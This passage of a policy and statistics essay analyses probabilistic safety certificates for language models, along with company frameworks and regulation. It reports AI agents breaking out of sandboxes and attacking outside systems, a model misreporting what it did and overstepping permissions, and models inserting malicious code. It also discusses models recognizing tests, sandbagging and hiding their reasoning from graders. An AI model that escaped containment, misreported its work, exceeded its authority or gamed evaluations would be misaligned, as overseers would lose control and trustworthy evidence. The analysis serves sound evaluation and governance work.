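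These limits apply to harm over a period of operation, whereas a certificate gives a rate of harmful replies per conversation. To convert one into the other, let *T* be the number of successful attacks per year that society would tolerate from a model's help. With *N* attempts a year, a chance *u* that a harmful reply gives the attacker a usable new ability, and a chance *s* that the attack then succeeds, the highest acceptable failure rate is

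$$p_{\max}=\frac{T}{N\,u\,s}$$

Suppose *T* is one attack in 10,000 years, and there are 1,000 attempts a year. If *u* is 1 in 100 and *s* is 1 in 1,000, the limit on *p* is 1%, and the developer needs about 300 clean conversations. If *u* and *s* are both ten times higher, the limit falls to 0.01%, and the developer needs about 30,000. Nobody knows *u* or *s* to within a factor of ten, so a developer could justify either limit.

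Koessler and colleagues similarly call risk estimates in general highly unreliable. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. A model's abilities are a less direct measure of danger, but testers can assess them more reliably. US nuclear regulators also use risk limits indirectly, to work out which safety measures are adequate.

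They argue for risk thresholds partly because a fixed limit makes companies act on their estimates and prevents motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. A certificate with a limit fixed in advance would have both benefits, even if the limit was somewhat arbitrary. They also warn that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates, and this objection applies fully to certificates. A developer that writes its own specification can lower its estimate by choosing weak attackers, without any dishonest arithmetic.

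Whoever sets the limit also has to weigh harms against benefits and decide how much the cost of safety measures should count and how to treat uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to do this. They also think risk thresholds should for now inform decisions, not determine them, which excludes a strict rule like the one above. A developer could adopt half of that rule and treat a high lower bound as a veto on release. A low upper bound would then only allow the rest of the safety review to go ahead.

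At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could base on capabilities, risk estimates or other factors. They have mostly chosen capabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory, "capability-based" national regulation in the United States.

Certificates could still be useful in such a system after a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could introduce unprecedented ones. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily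 prevent a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to customers although it had rated the model Critical for cybersecurity. Because "sufficiently minimized" isn't a numerical standard, a certificate for the model with its safeguards on would be relevant evidence about whether the developer has done enough.

### Amazon's use of certificates

*Lumos* bases its claim that major companies have already adopted this kind of certification on a single report from Amazon. Amazon's earlier report on Nova Premier, published in April 2025 before C3LLM, contains no probabilistic certificate. It shows what Amazon relied on when it released the model, which was one of the two safest in C3LLM's results.

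Amazon had published a Frontier Model Safety Framework with critical thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, and the automation of AI research. It tested Nova Premier against the first threshold using benchmarks of biological and chemical knowledge, along with red-teaming and uplift studies (which measure how much a model helps people) by the outside firm Nemesys Insights. For hacking, it combined benchmarks with tests by its own security experts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, helped review the results on AI research. Amazon concluded that the model was below all three thresholds. These tests mostly measure what a model can do, not how often it gives harmful answers.

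Amazon did calculate 95% confidence intervals, but for benchmarks of ability. Nova Premier scored 57.1%, plus or minus 6.9 points, on a set of difficult science questions. For a score *s* on *n* questions, the margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

This approximation is fine for a score near 50% but useless for certifying safety. If a model never fails, *s*(1 − *s*) is zero and so is the margin, no matter how few conversations the tester ran. The Clopper–Pearson formula avoids this problem.

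*Lumos* cites the report in which Amazon introduces its later Nova 2 models. Even if Amazon used certificates to evaluate these models, it may not have based the release decision on the certificates. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon again assessed the model's risks under that framework.

### Staged reviews and safety cases at OpenAI

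OpenAI has repeatedly changed its procedures since July 2026, when its agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In August it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. Employees then use it for practical work, and in the third stage the company releases it to outsiders. The model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During training, when it is least sure how the model will behave, the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has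 teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes.

For a model that can act on its own, a certificate just before release may come too late. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but training continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI could not assess that risk from a certificate for the finished model, but it could certify an intermediate version before giving that version more access.

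OpenAI has also started to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company's guidelines of 29 September apply only to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and not to deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it's hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

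A certificate would fit well into a safety case because the developer would have to justify the step from "fewer than 1% of these conversations fail" to "this model is safe to release". The developer would have to argue that the conversations are realistic, that the judge is accurate, and that attackers can't simply retry. A reviewer could then challenge each claim separately.

### Duties in the European Union

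Koessler and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act calls for measures against systemic risk that are proportionate to the risk's severity and probability. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how companies can comply. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to assess a model's systemic risks before placing the model on the market, to go ahead only if it finds those risks acceptable, and to send the EU's AI Office a report on how it reached that conclusion. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must define them in terms of capabilities and may add risk estimates.

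A probabilistic certificate could be one of those estimates in the report, but it wouldn't replace the assessment of capabilities. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices align with the Code and California's law. Besides model evaluations, the evidence it lists for such assessments includes outside research, market analyses, expert interviews, experience with earlier models and incident investigations. Most of these concern who might attack and what would follow, which a certificate leaves out.

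### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe (quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). These reasons had little to do with what C3LLM measures.

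GPT-6.1 Astra could have refused every question about weapons and still have had both faults, in which case a release rule based only on C3LLM's certificates would have allowed its release. OpenAI seems to have relied heavily on a comparison with the previous version, which is the easier kind of test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as fairly routine because the model wouldn't have been good for users, so it's unclear how much catastrophic risk influenced it.

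In principle, a tester could certify an agent's behavior in the same way. The specification would be a distribution of tasks, each with tools, permissions and a simulated environment, and a run would fail if the agent exceeded its permissions or misreported what it did. AISI's simulated hacking challenges come close to this. If their 100 scenarios were random draws, and if all runs of the same scenario had the same outcome, the 95% interval around GPT-6 Astra's rate of 29% would be about 20% to 39%.

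Some failures may be easier to judge than harmful advice. To detect a false report, the judge can compare the agent's account with a log of its actions, which doesn't require specialist knowledge such as chemistry. It can be harder to decide whether an agent exceeded its authority, because users often don't spell out what they permit. Adding one sentence to the instructions made a large difference in AISI's tests, so the specification would have to include how explicit the instructions are. A certificate based on carefully written instructions would be of little use to a customer who writes careless ones.

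An agent that gives up immediately never exceeds its authority, so a second certificate would have to cover how often an agent completes permitted tasks. OpenAI faced this trade-off with GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at avoiding "laziness", or stopping before finishing a task. Jain said that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

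The Clopper–Pearson formula also requires independent runs. If one of 100 agents finds a way out and tells the others, the tester may count 100 failures that all have one cause. Separate sandboxes prevent this only if they keep the agents isolated, and OpenAI now tests whether its agents can contact agents they should be isolated from. In real use, agents often work together, so a tester might have to treat a whole group as a single run. Large samples would then be very expensive.

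### When the model changes

A provider that retrains a closed model or replaces a filter after release might hope to carry the old certificate over to the new version. If *d* is the share of conversations in which the judge's verdict on the new version differs from its verdict on the old one, then

$$p_{\text{new}}\le p_{\text{old}}+d$$

because the new version can add failures only where the verdicts differ. This looks cheap, but the developer would need about 3,000 conversations with identical verdicts to show that *d* is below 0.1%. It could spend the same effort on a new certificate for the new version.

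If a developer makes a filter stricter after certification, the old upper bound on the failure rate still holds for single questions, because the new filter only blocks more. It might not hold for conversations, because a blocked reply changes the model's input in later turns, and the model might then answer a question that it would otherwise have refused. The failure rate in conversations probably still falls, but the old bound doesn't prove that it does.

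### Training for the test

A developer who knows the specification can also train the model to pass. C3LLM's code is public, and its harmful goals come from a public benchmark. A model that learned to refuse only the 100 questions in a scenario would get an excellent certificate for that scenario. The certificate would be valid, but it would not cover any other harmful questions.

Developers can accidentally train a model to score well on a certification test without making it safer. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that test questions may end up in a model's training data, so that the model does well by recognizing them. It also warns that a judge may rate a reply as safe because it includes a warning, even if the rest is harmful. A developer that used the same judge in training and in certification could therefore teach its model to add warnings instead of withholding harmful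 information.

Training against a specification is a problem when the distribution is narrow or the judge makes predictable mistakes. If the distribution is broad enough, the best way to pass is to make the model safer, which is what the developer should want.

Keeping the specification secret is an obvious remedy, but testing a closed model reveals the questions to its provider. A C3LLM certificate with random questions takes 50 conversations, each using five of the 100 questions. Any given question has a 7.7% chance (0.95<sup>50</sup>) of never being used, so after one certificate the provider's logs contain about 92 of the 100. An outside tester can keep the questions for an open-weight model secret by running it on their own machines. Inside a company, a team that has no part in training could hold the questions and make sure nobody trains on the logs.

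Drawing a fresh sample from the same 100 questions doesn't help either once the model has learned them. Anthropic recommends new and varied test data. A certificate could provide this by defining the distribution as a process for writing questions instead of a fixed list. Each conversation would get new questions, and the interval would also apply to questions that nobody has written yet. A certificate with 300 conversations of five messages would need 1,500 questions, so a language model would have to write them, and a developer could learn to anticipate that model's habits.

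### Models that recognize tests

New questions don't solve the problem if the model can tell that it is taking a test and behaves better because of this. Suppose it recognizes a share *r* of the test conversations, never fails in those, and fails in the others as often as it would with real attackers. If the upper bound from the test is *q*<sub>U</sub>, the failure rate with real attackers satisfies only

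$$p\le\frac{q_U}{1-r}$$

If a model recognizes half of its tests and behaves safely in those, the real rate could be 2% even though the certificate's upper bound is 1%. If it recognizes 90% of them, the real rate could be 10%, and if it recognizes all of them, the certificate provides no upper bound. A certificate of danger remains valid, because better behavior in tests only reduces its lower bound.

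C3LLM's conversations are probably not hard to recognize as tests. Few real users ask five questions about the same dangerous subject in random order, including one about a story that hasn't been mentioned. Conversations with a simulated user should be harder to recognize.

To use the formula, the developer needs an upper limit on *r*. Searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested gives only a lower limit, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. OpenAI similarly says that monitoring works better when a model writes down its intention to cheat. The company's September guidelines say that developers should track whether models recognize tests and set limits that block further progress if models recognize them too often. They also say that automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model rewarded for its reasoning could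 learn to hide what it was thinking.

Capability thresholds have the same weakness. A model that deliberately performs badly on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, may appear to be below a threshold it has already crossed. In 2025, OpenAI listed sandbagging as an area that still needed better tests. Other evidence may help. OpenAI has agreed to give four outside evaluators access to training data and unfinished versions of its models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

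### Repeating the certificate on live traffic

A provider could sample real conversations after release instead of inventing them. The model would have no test to recognize, and the sample would cover new attacks as soon as people start using them. OpenAI says it already monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, so it has some of the systems this would require.

Dangerous conversations are hard to count because they are rare. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and a monitor flags 1,000 of them as possibly related to weapons. Reviewers read a random sample of 300 flagged conversations and 3,000 of the 999,000 unflagged ones, and find no failures in either group. By the rule of three, with 95% confidence for each group, at most about ten of the flagged conversations failed, and at most 0.1% of the unflagged ones, or about 1,000 a day. Nearly all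 of the remaining uncertainty is about failures the monitor may have missed.

The provider can reduce it by testing the monitor with simulated attacks, but these again may not be realistic. Live sampling works better as an alarm. If reviewers find several failures among the flagged conversations, the provider knows that its pre-release certificate no longer describes the service and can tighten the filters or withdraw the model, though some users may already have the answers by then.

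## What a certificate can tell the public, and who should issue it

Wang and colleagues write that their certificates can inform the public of the potential harms of interacting with language models. But C3LLM measures how a model responds to people who want to do harm, and most of those people's possible victims take no part in the conversations.

### What different readers could decide

A C3LLM certificate hardly helps most users decide which chatbot to use or how far to trust it. Suppose a woman who uses a chatbot for recipes reads that it gives harmful replies in up to half of conversations about making toxins. Switching to another chatbot would not protect her from people who keep using the first one to make poison.

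As a citizen, she has more use for the figure. Suppose the victims of an attack are random members of a population of size *P*. Her yearly risk from misuse of language models is then roughly

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_m N_m\,p_m\,u_m\,s_m\,H_m$$

where the sum covers every model *m* that attackers can use. As before, *N* is the number of attempts, *p* the chance of a harmful reply, *u* the chance that the reply gives the attacker a usable new ability, and *s* the chance that the attack then succeeds. *H* is the number of people each attack harms.

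She would also need certificates for the whole market. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year on a model that fails half the time, and its developer then cuts the failure rate to 1%. If the attackers all move to an equally capable model that fails 60% of the time, the number of harmful replies rises from 500 to 600.

Users could learn more from certificates for failures that affect them directly. The bias certificates from the same group are closer to this. A parent might also want a certificate for conversations in which a teenager mentions self-harm.

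An organization that buys a model can use a misuse certificate to choose between models or decide whether to add a filter. Suppose a bank expects 20 people a year to try to misuse its customer chatbot, once each. An upper bound of 7.1% allows an average of up to 1.4 harmful conversations a year, and an upper bound of 1% allows up to 0.2. The bank can rely on these figures only if the test covered its system prompt and filters, and if the people who try to misuse its chatbot resemble the simulated attackers.

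Researchers and journalists can check what companies claim. If a company says its model fails in less than 1% of conversations, three failures in 50 are enough to contradict the claim, provided the testers use the company's specification. With a different specification, both figures could be correct.

Legislators can treat a high lower bound as evidence that voluntary safeguards haven't stopped a model from answering dangerous questions, but they would need other evidence to estimate how many attacks result. A low upper bound is a poor reason to reject a law, because the law would also apply to models that nobody has tested yet.

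### Putting a result into words

A newspaper could correctly report DeepSeek-R1's worst cybercrime result like this:

Researchers from the University of Illinois and Amazon tested DeepSeek-R1 on 40 cybercrime goals, using 50 computer-generated conversations of five questions each per goal. About two thirds of the conversations included text meant to get past the model's safeguards. For a typical goal, another AI model judged that DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful information in 42 or 43 of the 50 conversations. Allowing for chance, the rate for such conversations could be from about 72% to 94%. The researchers did not test ordinary conversations, or whether a criminal could have used the answers.

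A misleading version would be much shorter:

> Scientists certify with 95% confidence that DeepSeek-R1 causes a catastrophe in more than 70% of conversations.

The second version takes both its numbers from the study, but it describes conversations about cybercrime as conversations in general, and harmful replies as catastrophes. It also applies the confidence level of a single scenario's interval to the whole model. An advertiser could instead understate the risk by announcing that Nova Premier had a "certified cybercrime risk of 0%", when 0% is only the lower end of an interval that extends to 7.1%.

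People easily lose track of what a percentage refers to. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"*, asked pedestrians in five cities what such a forecast means. New York was the only city where a majority chose the standard meaning, that it rains on three out of ten days like tomorrow. People in the four European cities preferred to think it would rain for 30% of the time. If people misread a forecast they hear every day, they will probably misread a percentage of simulated conversations too. They can at least see what the researchers counted if the result is given as "in 42 or 43 of 50 test conversations".

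Training in statistics doesn't stop people from misreading confidence intervals. Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Misinterpretation of Confidence Intervals*, gave researchers and psychology students six false statements about a confidence interval. On average, participants in both groups accepted more than three.

A grade is easier to read than an interval but gives less information. MLCommons, a consortium whose members include AI companies, publishes a safety benchmark called AILuminate with five grades from Poor to Excellent. To earn the top grade, a model must give unsafe replies to fewer than 0.1% of test prompts, while the lower grades depend on how it compares with reference systems. "Good" therefore means something like "about as safe as the reference systems", and a reader who doesn't know how often those systems fail can't tell how often the model does.

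An overall grade can also hide the rare dangers that matter most. Suppose an index uses 1,000 prompts for each of 12 kinds of hazard. If a model gave 11 unsafe replies about weapons and none about anything else, its rate on weapons would be 1.1%, but its overall rate would be 0.09%, low enough for a top grade if the limit were 0.1%.

A label may also increase trust regardless of what it covers. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports a survey, cited by the British Standards Institution (BSI), in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organization validated them. This is a little worrying because their answer doesn't depend on what the organization validated. However, BSI sells such validation, and people may not act as they say they would in a survey. Biometric Update advises organizations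 to ask what is being assessed, against which requirements, by whom, and what the certificate will be recognized for.

### Testing from outside

Someone outside the company needs only an account, a judge and the published code to make a certificate, and a newspaper or university department could afford to do it. Suppose each reply has about 800 tokens, and the provider charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A conversation of five questions then costs about 9 cents, a certificate about $4, and all 272 certificates for one model about $1,200, plus a few hundred dollars for the judge.

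The larger problem is getting permission. Terms of service often forbid attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and 272 certificates involve 68,000 questions related to weapons or cybercrime. A provider might suspend the account after the first dozen conversations. Even if all twelve passed without a catastrophic response, the upper bound on the risk of one would be 26%, which is almost no evidence of safety.

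But a suspension is also a safeguard, since it would stop a real attacker too. The tester could include suspensions in the test by treating each account as one attacker and counting the accounts that get a harmful reply before the provider closes them. This would describe the service more accurately, but a sample of 50 would require 50 accounts, and opening them might break the terms of service again.

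*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes a legal and a technical safe harbor for researchers who test models in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Companies would promise not to sue these researchers. They would also protect the researchers' accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities or other independent bodies approve researchers, or by offering a fair appeal.

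Criminals could pose as researchers to get protected accounts. Having an independent body approve applicants reduces this risk, but it could exclude people without institutional backing, such as freelance journalists. If the provider never suspends protected accounts, the certificate describes the service without its account controls, and the tester should say so.

Outsiders usually can't be sure that the same system answers throughout the test. Suppose a provider changes its filter halfway through 50 conversations, and the failure rate falls from 30% to zero. The tester will measure a rate of about 15%, which describes neither version. Testers can reduce this problem by requesting a dated version of the model and running the whole sample quickly, but the provider may still change the filters around that version.

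Most outsiders can only start testing after the release, when people may already have downloaded an open-weight model.

### Publishing the specification

Outsiders can't check a certificate without the specification, but publishing the specification can help attackers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries could use their specifications to search more systematically for harmful replies. They say they have restricted their examples and datasets to standard benchmarks. The harmful goals do come from these benchmarks, but the researchers had language models write the 100 questions around each goal.

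A certificate of danger makes this problem worse because its specification is, in effect, an attack with a published success rate. If the lower bound for a scenario is 70%, someone who runs the same sampler on the same model can expect at least a 70% chance of a harmful reply on the first try, even with no hacking knowledge. The specification behind a certificate of safety is less dangerous to publish, at least until someone runs it on a weaker model. But it also gives developers questions to train on, which could spoil later tests.

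Publishing C3LLM's questions probably adds little to what a capable attacker could already do, because anyone who knows the method can have ordinary language models write similar ones. Publishing questions written by weapons experts could help an attacker more.

A tester can fairly safely publish the sampling program, the rule for failure and the number of conversations, and give the questions and transcripts only to a few vetted reviewers. The tester can also publish a digital fingerprint of the questions before the test, so that nobody can replace them unnoticed. If a reviewer checks a random 100 of the judge's labels and finds no mistakes, the judge's error rate is at most about 3%, with 95% confidence. For a closed model, the tester can tell the provider about a problem first and publish the details once the provider has fixed it. Delaying publication helps less with an open-weight model,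 because nobody can patch the downloaded copies.

California's Senate Bill 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, has a similar rule for the organizations that will assess AI models. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an assessor may redact the documents it submits when necessary to protect public safety, cybersecurity, national security or trade secrets. It must describe and justify the redaction in any published version, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Testers could adopt the same rule for specifications, perhaps without the trade-secret exception, because a developer could use that exception to hide a weak test.

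### Amazon's part in C3LLM

C3LLM has six authors, three of whom worked at Amazon, and a research gift from Amazon supported the project. Amazon's Nova Premier ranked as one of the two safest of the six models. The ranking alone is weak evidence of bias, because any one of the six had a one in three chance of being in the top two by luck.

Several details of the study make deliberate favoritism less likely. The three models that wrote the questions came from Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, and the judge came from OpenAI. Wang and colleagues also attribute Nova Premier's low failure rates largely to built-in guardrails, which gives the model itself less credit.

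However, sponsors can influence a study through choices that look reasonable, such as which models to include and whether to compare a filtered service with unfiltered models. Nova Premier is also the only one of the six models missing from both the results on other illegal activities and the tests of different settings. There may be an innocent reason, such as cost, but readers can't tell whether Amazon's model would have done as well in a third subject, or whether longer conversations would have weakened it.

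Because the code is public, anyone can rerun the tests. This would detect a false count or a programming error but not a biased specification, because the new run would repeat the same choices. To detect that bias, a team with no connection to Amazon would have to write its own questions, choose its own judge and test all six models on every subject. The team might also find that the Nova Premier service has changed since the original test.

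### Who should issue a certificate

A developer has the best access to its own model, but it can choose weak attackers or a lenient judge. Even an honest developer can miss a problem. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, because a partner had left internet access on by mistake. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the company's later admission, "Our pre-release auditing did not warn us."

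A paid assessor can get similar access through a contract. SB 813 lets its assessors charge market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to favor the developer, but the developer can still hire a more lenient assessor next time, or commission several assessments and publish only the best one. A public register of every assessment, set up before testing begins, would expose this.

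A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much such arrangements can matter. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers then assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

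Regulators could treat certificates the same way by assigning assessors at random, paying them from a fund that all developers pay into, and having someone else relabel a sample of the transcripts. Unlike people who measure smoke, AI assessors also have to decide what to measure, so random assignment would work best if they all followed a common specification.

A nonprofit index such as AILuminate can provide a certificate. It gives every model the same test, so its results are easier to compare than those of assessors who each design their own. MLCommons, which runs the index, also keeps its official test prompts private and publishes a separate practice set, which makes it harder for developers to train their models for the test. However, its members include companies whose models it grades, though competing companies have some reason to stop one another from biasing the grades. A public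 index is also poorly suited to handling the most dangerous material, such as expert questions about weapons.

A government institute doesn't need developers' money and can employ people with access to classified information. But it may need developers' permission to test their models before release. Brinsa cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic launched its Mythos 5.1 model without giving AISI access beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out of a frontier release. Anthropic has not explained why. A government can also have political reasons to prefer one ranking over another.

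Independence matters for interpreting results as well as producing them. AISI and Anthropic both reran a case from AISI's July tests in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. Brinsa reports that in Anthropic's reruns, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time and newer Anthropic models did so 0% to 13% of the time. Anthropic doubts that the newer models did better because they recognized the test. AISI found that newer Anthropic models talk about being tested much more often, so it couldn't tell whether they were better behaved or just more aware of being tested. A narrower confidence interval would not settle this disagreement. If the public had seen only Anthropic's interpretation, the newer models would have looked more clearly safe.

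For catastrophic misuse, the best issuer is probably a government institute with a legal right to test models before release, or an assessor that such an institute assigns and pays. Developers should still run their own tests and publish the results as their own claims. Nonprofits and universities can run safer versions of the official tests, which would at least show whether the official result is plausible.

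### What the laws and schemes require

The main American laws and proposals of late 2026 mostly concern processes and disclosures. The table also includes three schemes from BSI in Britain and a proposal by Nobel laureate and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

| Law, scheme or proposal | What it asks for | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments | Disclosure |
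| California SB 813 | The state sets criteria for independent assessors, whom developers may hire | Process |
| California AB 1405 | The state keeps a register of AI auditors | Disclosure and standards for auditors |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits | Process |
| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator checks whether a company's controls work | Process |
| Executive Order 14409 | The government measures models' cyber capabilities | Measured capability, in secret |
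| BSI test for language model applications | BSI tests how well an application performs | Measured performance |
| BSI risk management assessment | BSI examines how a company manages a product's risks | Process |
| BSI biometric assessment | BSI reviews documents, quality management and, where applicable, models and data | Mostly process |
| Hinton's proposal | A regulator approves a model on statistical evidence | Measured harm and benefit |

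Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize their assessments of that risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. A developer could include a probabilistic certificate in its summary, but could also describe its tests without giving a failure rate. Singer and colleagues add that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

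SB 813 comes closest to creating a profession that could issue certificates. Applicants have to tell California's Government Operations Agency which benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, and the agency must consider their expertise and independence. However, the law defines an audit as an examination of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. It doesn't require any developer to hire an assessor, and it says that the state doesn't endorse any model.

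According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have had a state commission set a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", with criteria for safety, reliability and security. The final law contains neither standard, so there is no state limit to compare a certified failure rate against.

The public will also have to wait, and may not learn much about particular models. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, but the agency has until January 2028 to develop its criteria. Each assessor submits its first annual report at least a year after the agency designates it, so if the agency takes until the deadline, no reports will arrive before 2029. The reports must summarize the assessors' standards and methods but need not include their findings about each model. In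 a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the standards identified under the law would be relevant but not conclusive. A certificate could therefore help a developer defend itself, but plaintiffs could still challenge the specification.

The governor signed AB 1405 on the same day. CIO Dive describes it as a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. A buyer could use the registry to find out who issued a certificate, but not whether a failure rate of 5% is acceptable.

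The White House accord, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and fits on one page, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes. Each company agrees to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks whether its controls, monitoring and detection systems function as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves. The auditors report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must ensure the company fixes any problems. An auditor could use sampled conversations to check a filter, but the public would see the result only if the company chose to publish it.

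Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, sets up a classified process for testing how capable models are at cyberattacks. It asks participating developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable ones before releasing them to selected "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes adding federally funded research centers as assessors, since they don't depend on developers' money. This would probably make the tests more reliable, but the public still wouldn't see the results.

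BSI launched its schemes on 14 October 2026. Its test for language models covers the finished application, including the customer's own data, prompts and guardrails, which is what a buyer needs. But it measures qualities such as correctness, factual consistency and toxicity, not how often the application would help someone build a weapon. Companies that pass the separate risk management assessment get a certificate and the BSI Mark of Trust. That certificate shows BSI approved how the company manages risk, but a customer could easily mistake it for a measurement of the risk itself.

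### A regulator like the one for drugs

Before companies release a model, Hinton wants them to give "very good statistical evidence to an independent authority" that it does more good than harm, Tom's Guide reports in *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. His example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In a podcast interview quoted in Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*, he said the work needed to convince the FDA about a new drug costs "about $1 billion".

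With a budget of $1 billion, sample size would hardly be a problem. At about 10 cents per conversation, including the judge, the 3 million clean conversations needed for an upper bound of one in a million would cost $300,000. If the judge wrongly flagged 3% of them and experts charged $50 to review each flagged conversation, that would add $4.5 million. The total is less than half a percent of the budget.

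Most of the money would have to pay for evidence that a certificate can't provide. The regulator would want tests with realistic attackers, and trials of whether people with the model's help can do what they otherwise couldn't. It would also need estimates of the model's benefits, which a certificate doesn't measure, because Hinton's standard is that a model should do more good than harm. Drug trials can compare benefits and harms in the same patients, whereas a model may help millions of people and contribute to one attack that harms thousands of others.

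A drug also stays the same after approval, while a developer can change a model, its filters or its permissions at any time. Brinsa argues that approval should apply to a documented combination of the model, the actions it may take and the controls around it, and that someone should check the evidence again when these change. A regulator would therefore have to decide which changes need a new certificate. Developers might put off urgent fixes if every filter update needed one, but the certificate would soon be out of date if no update did.
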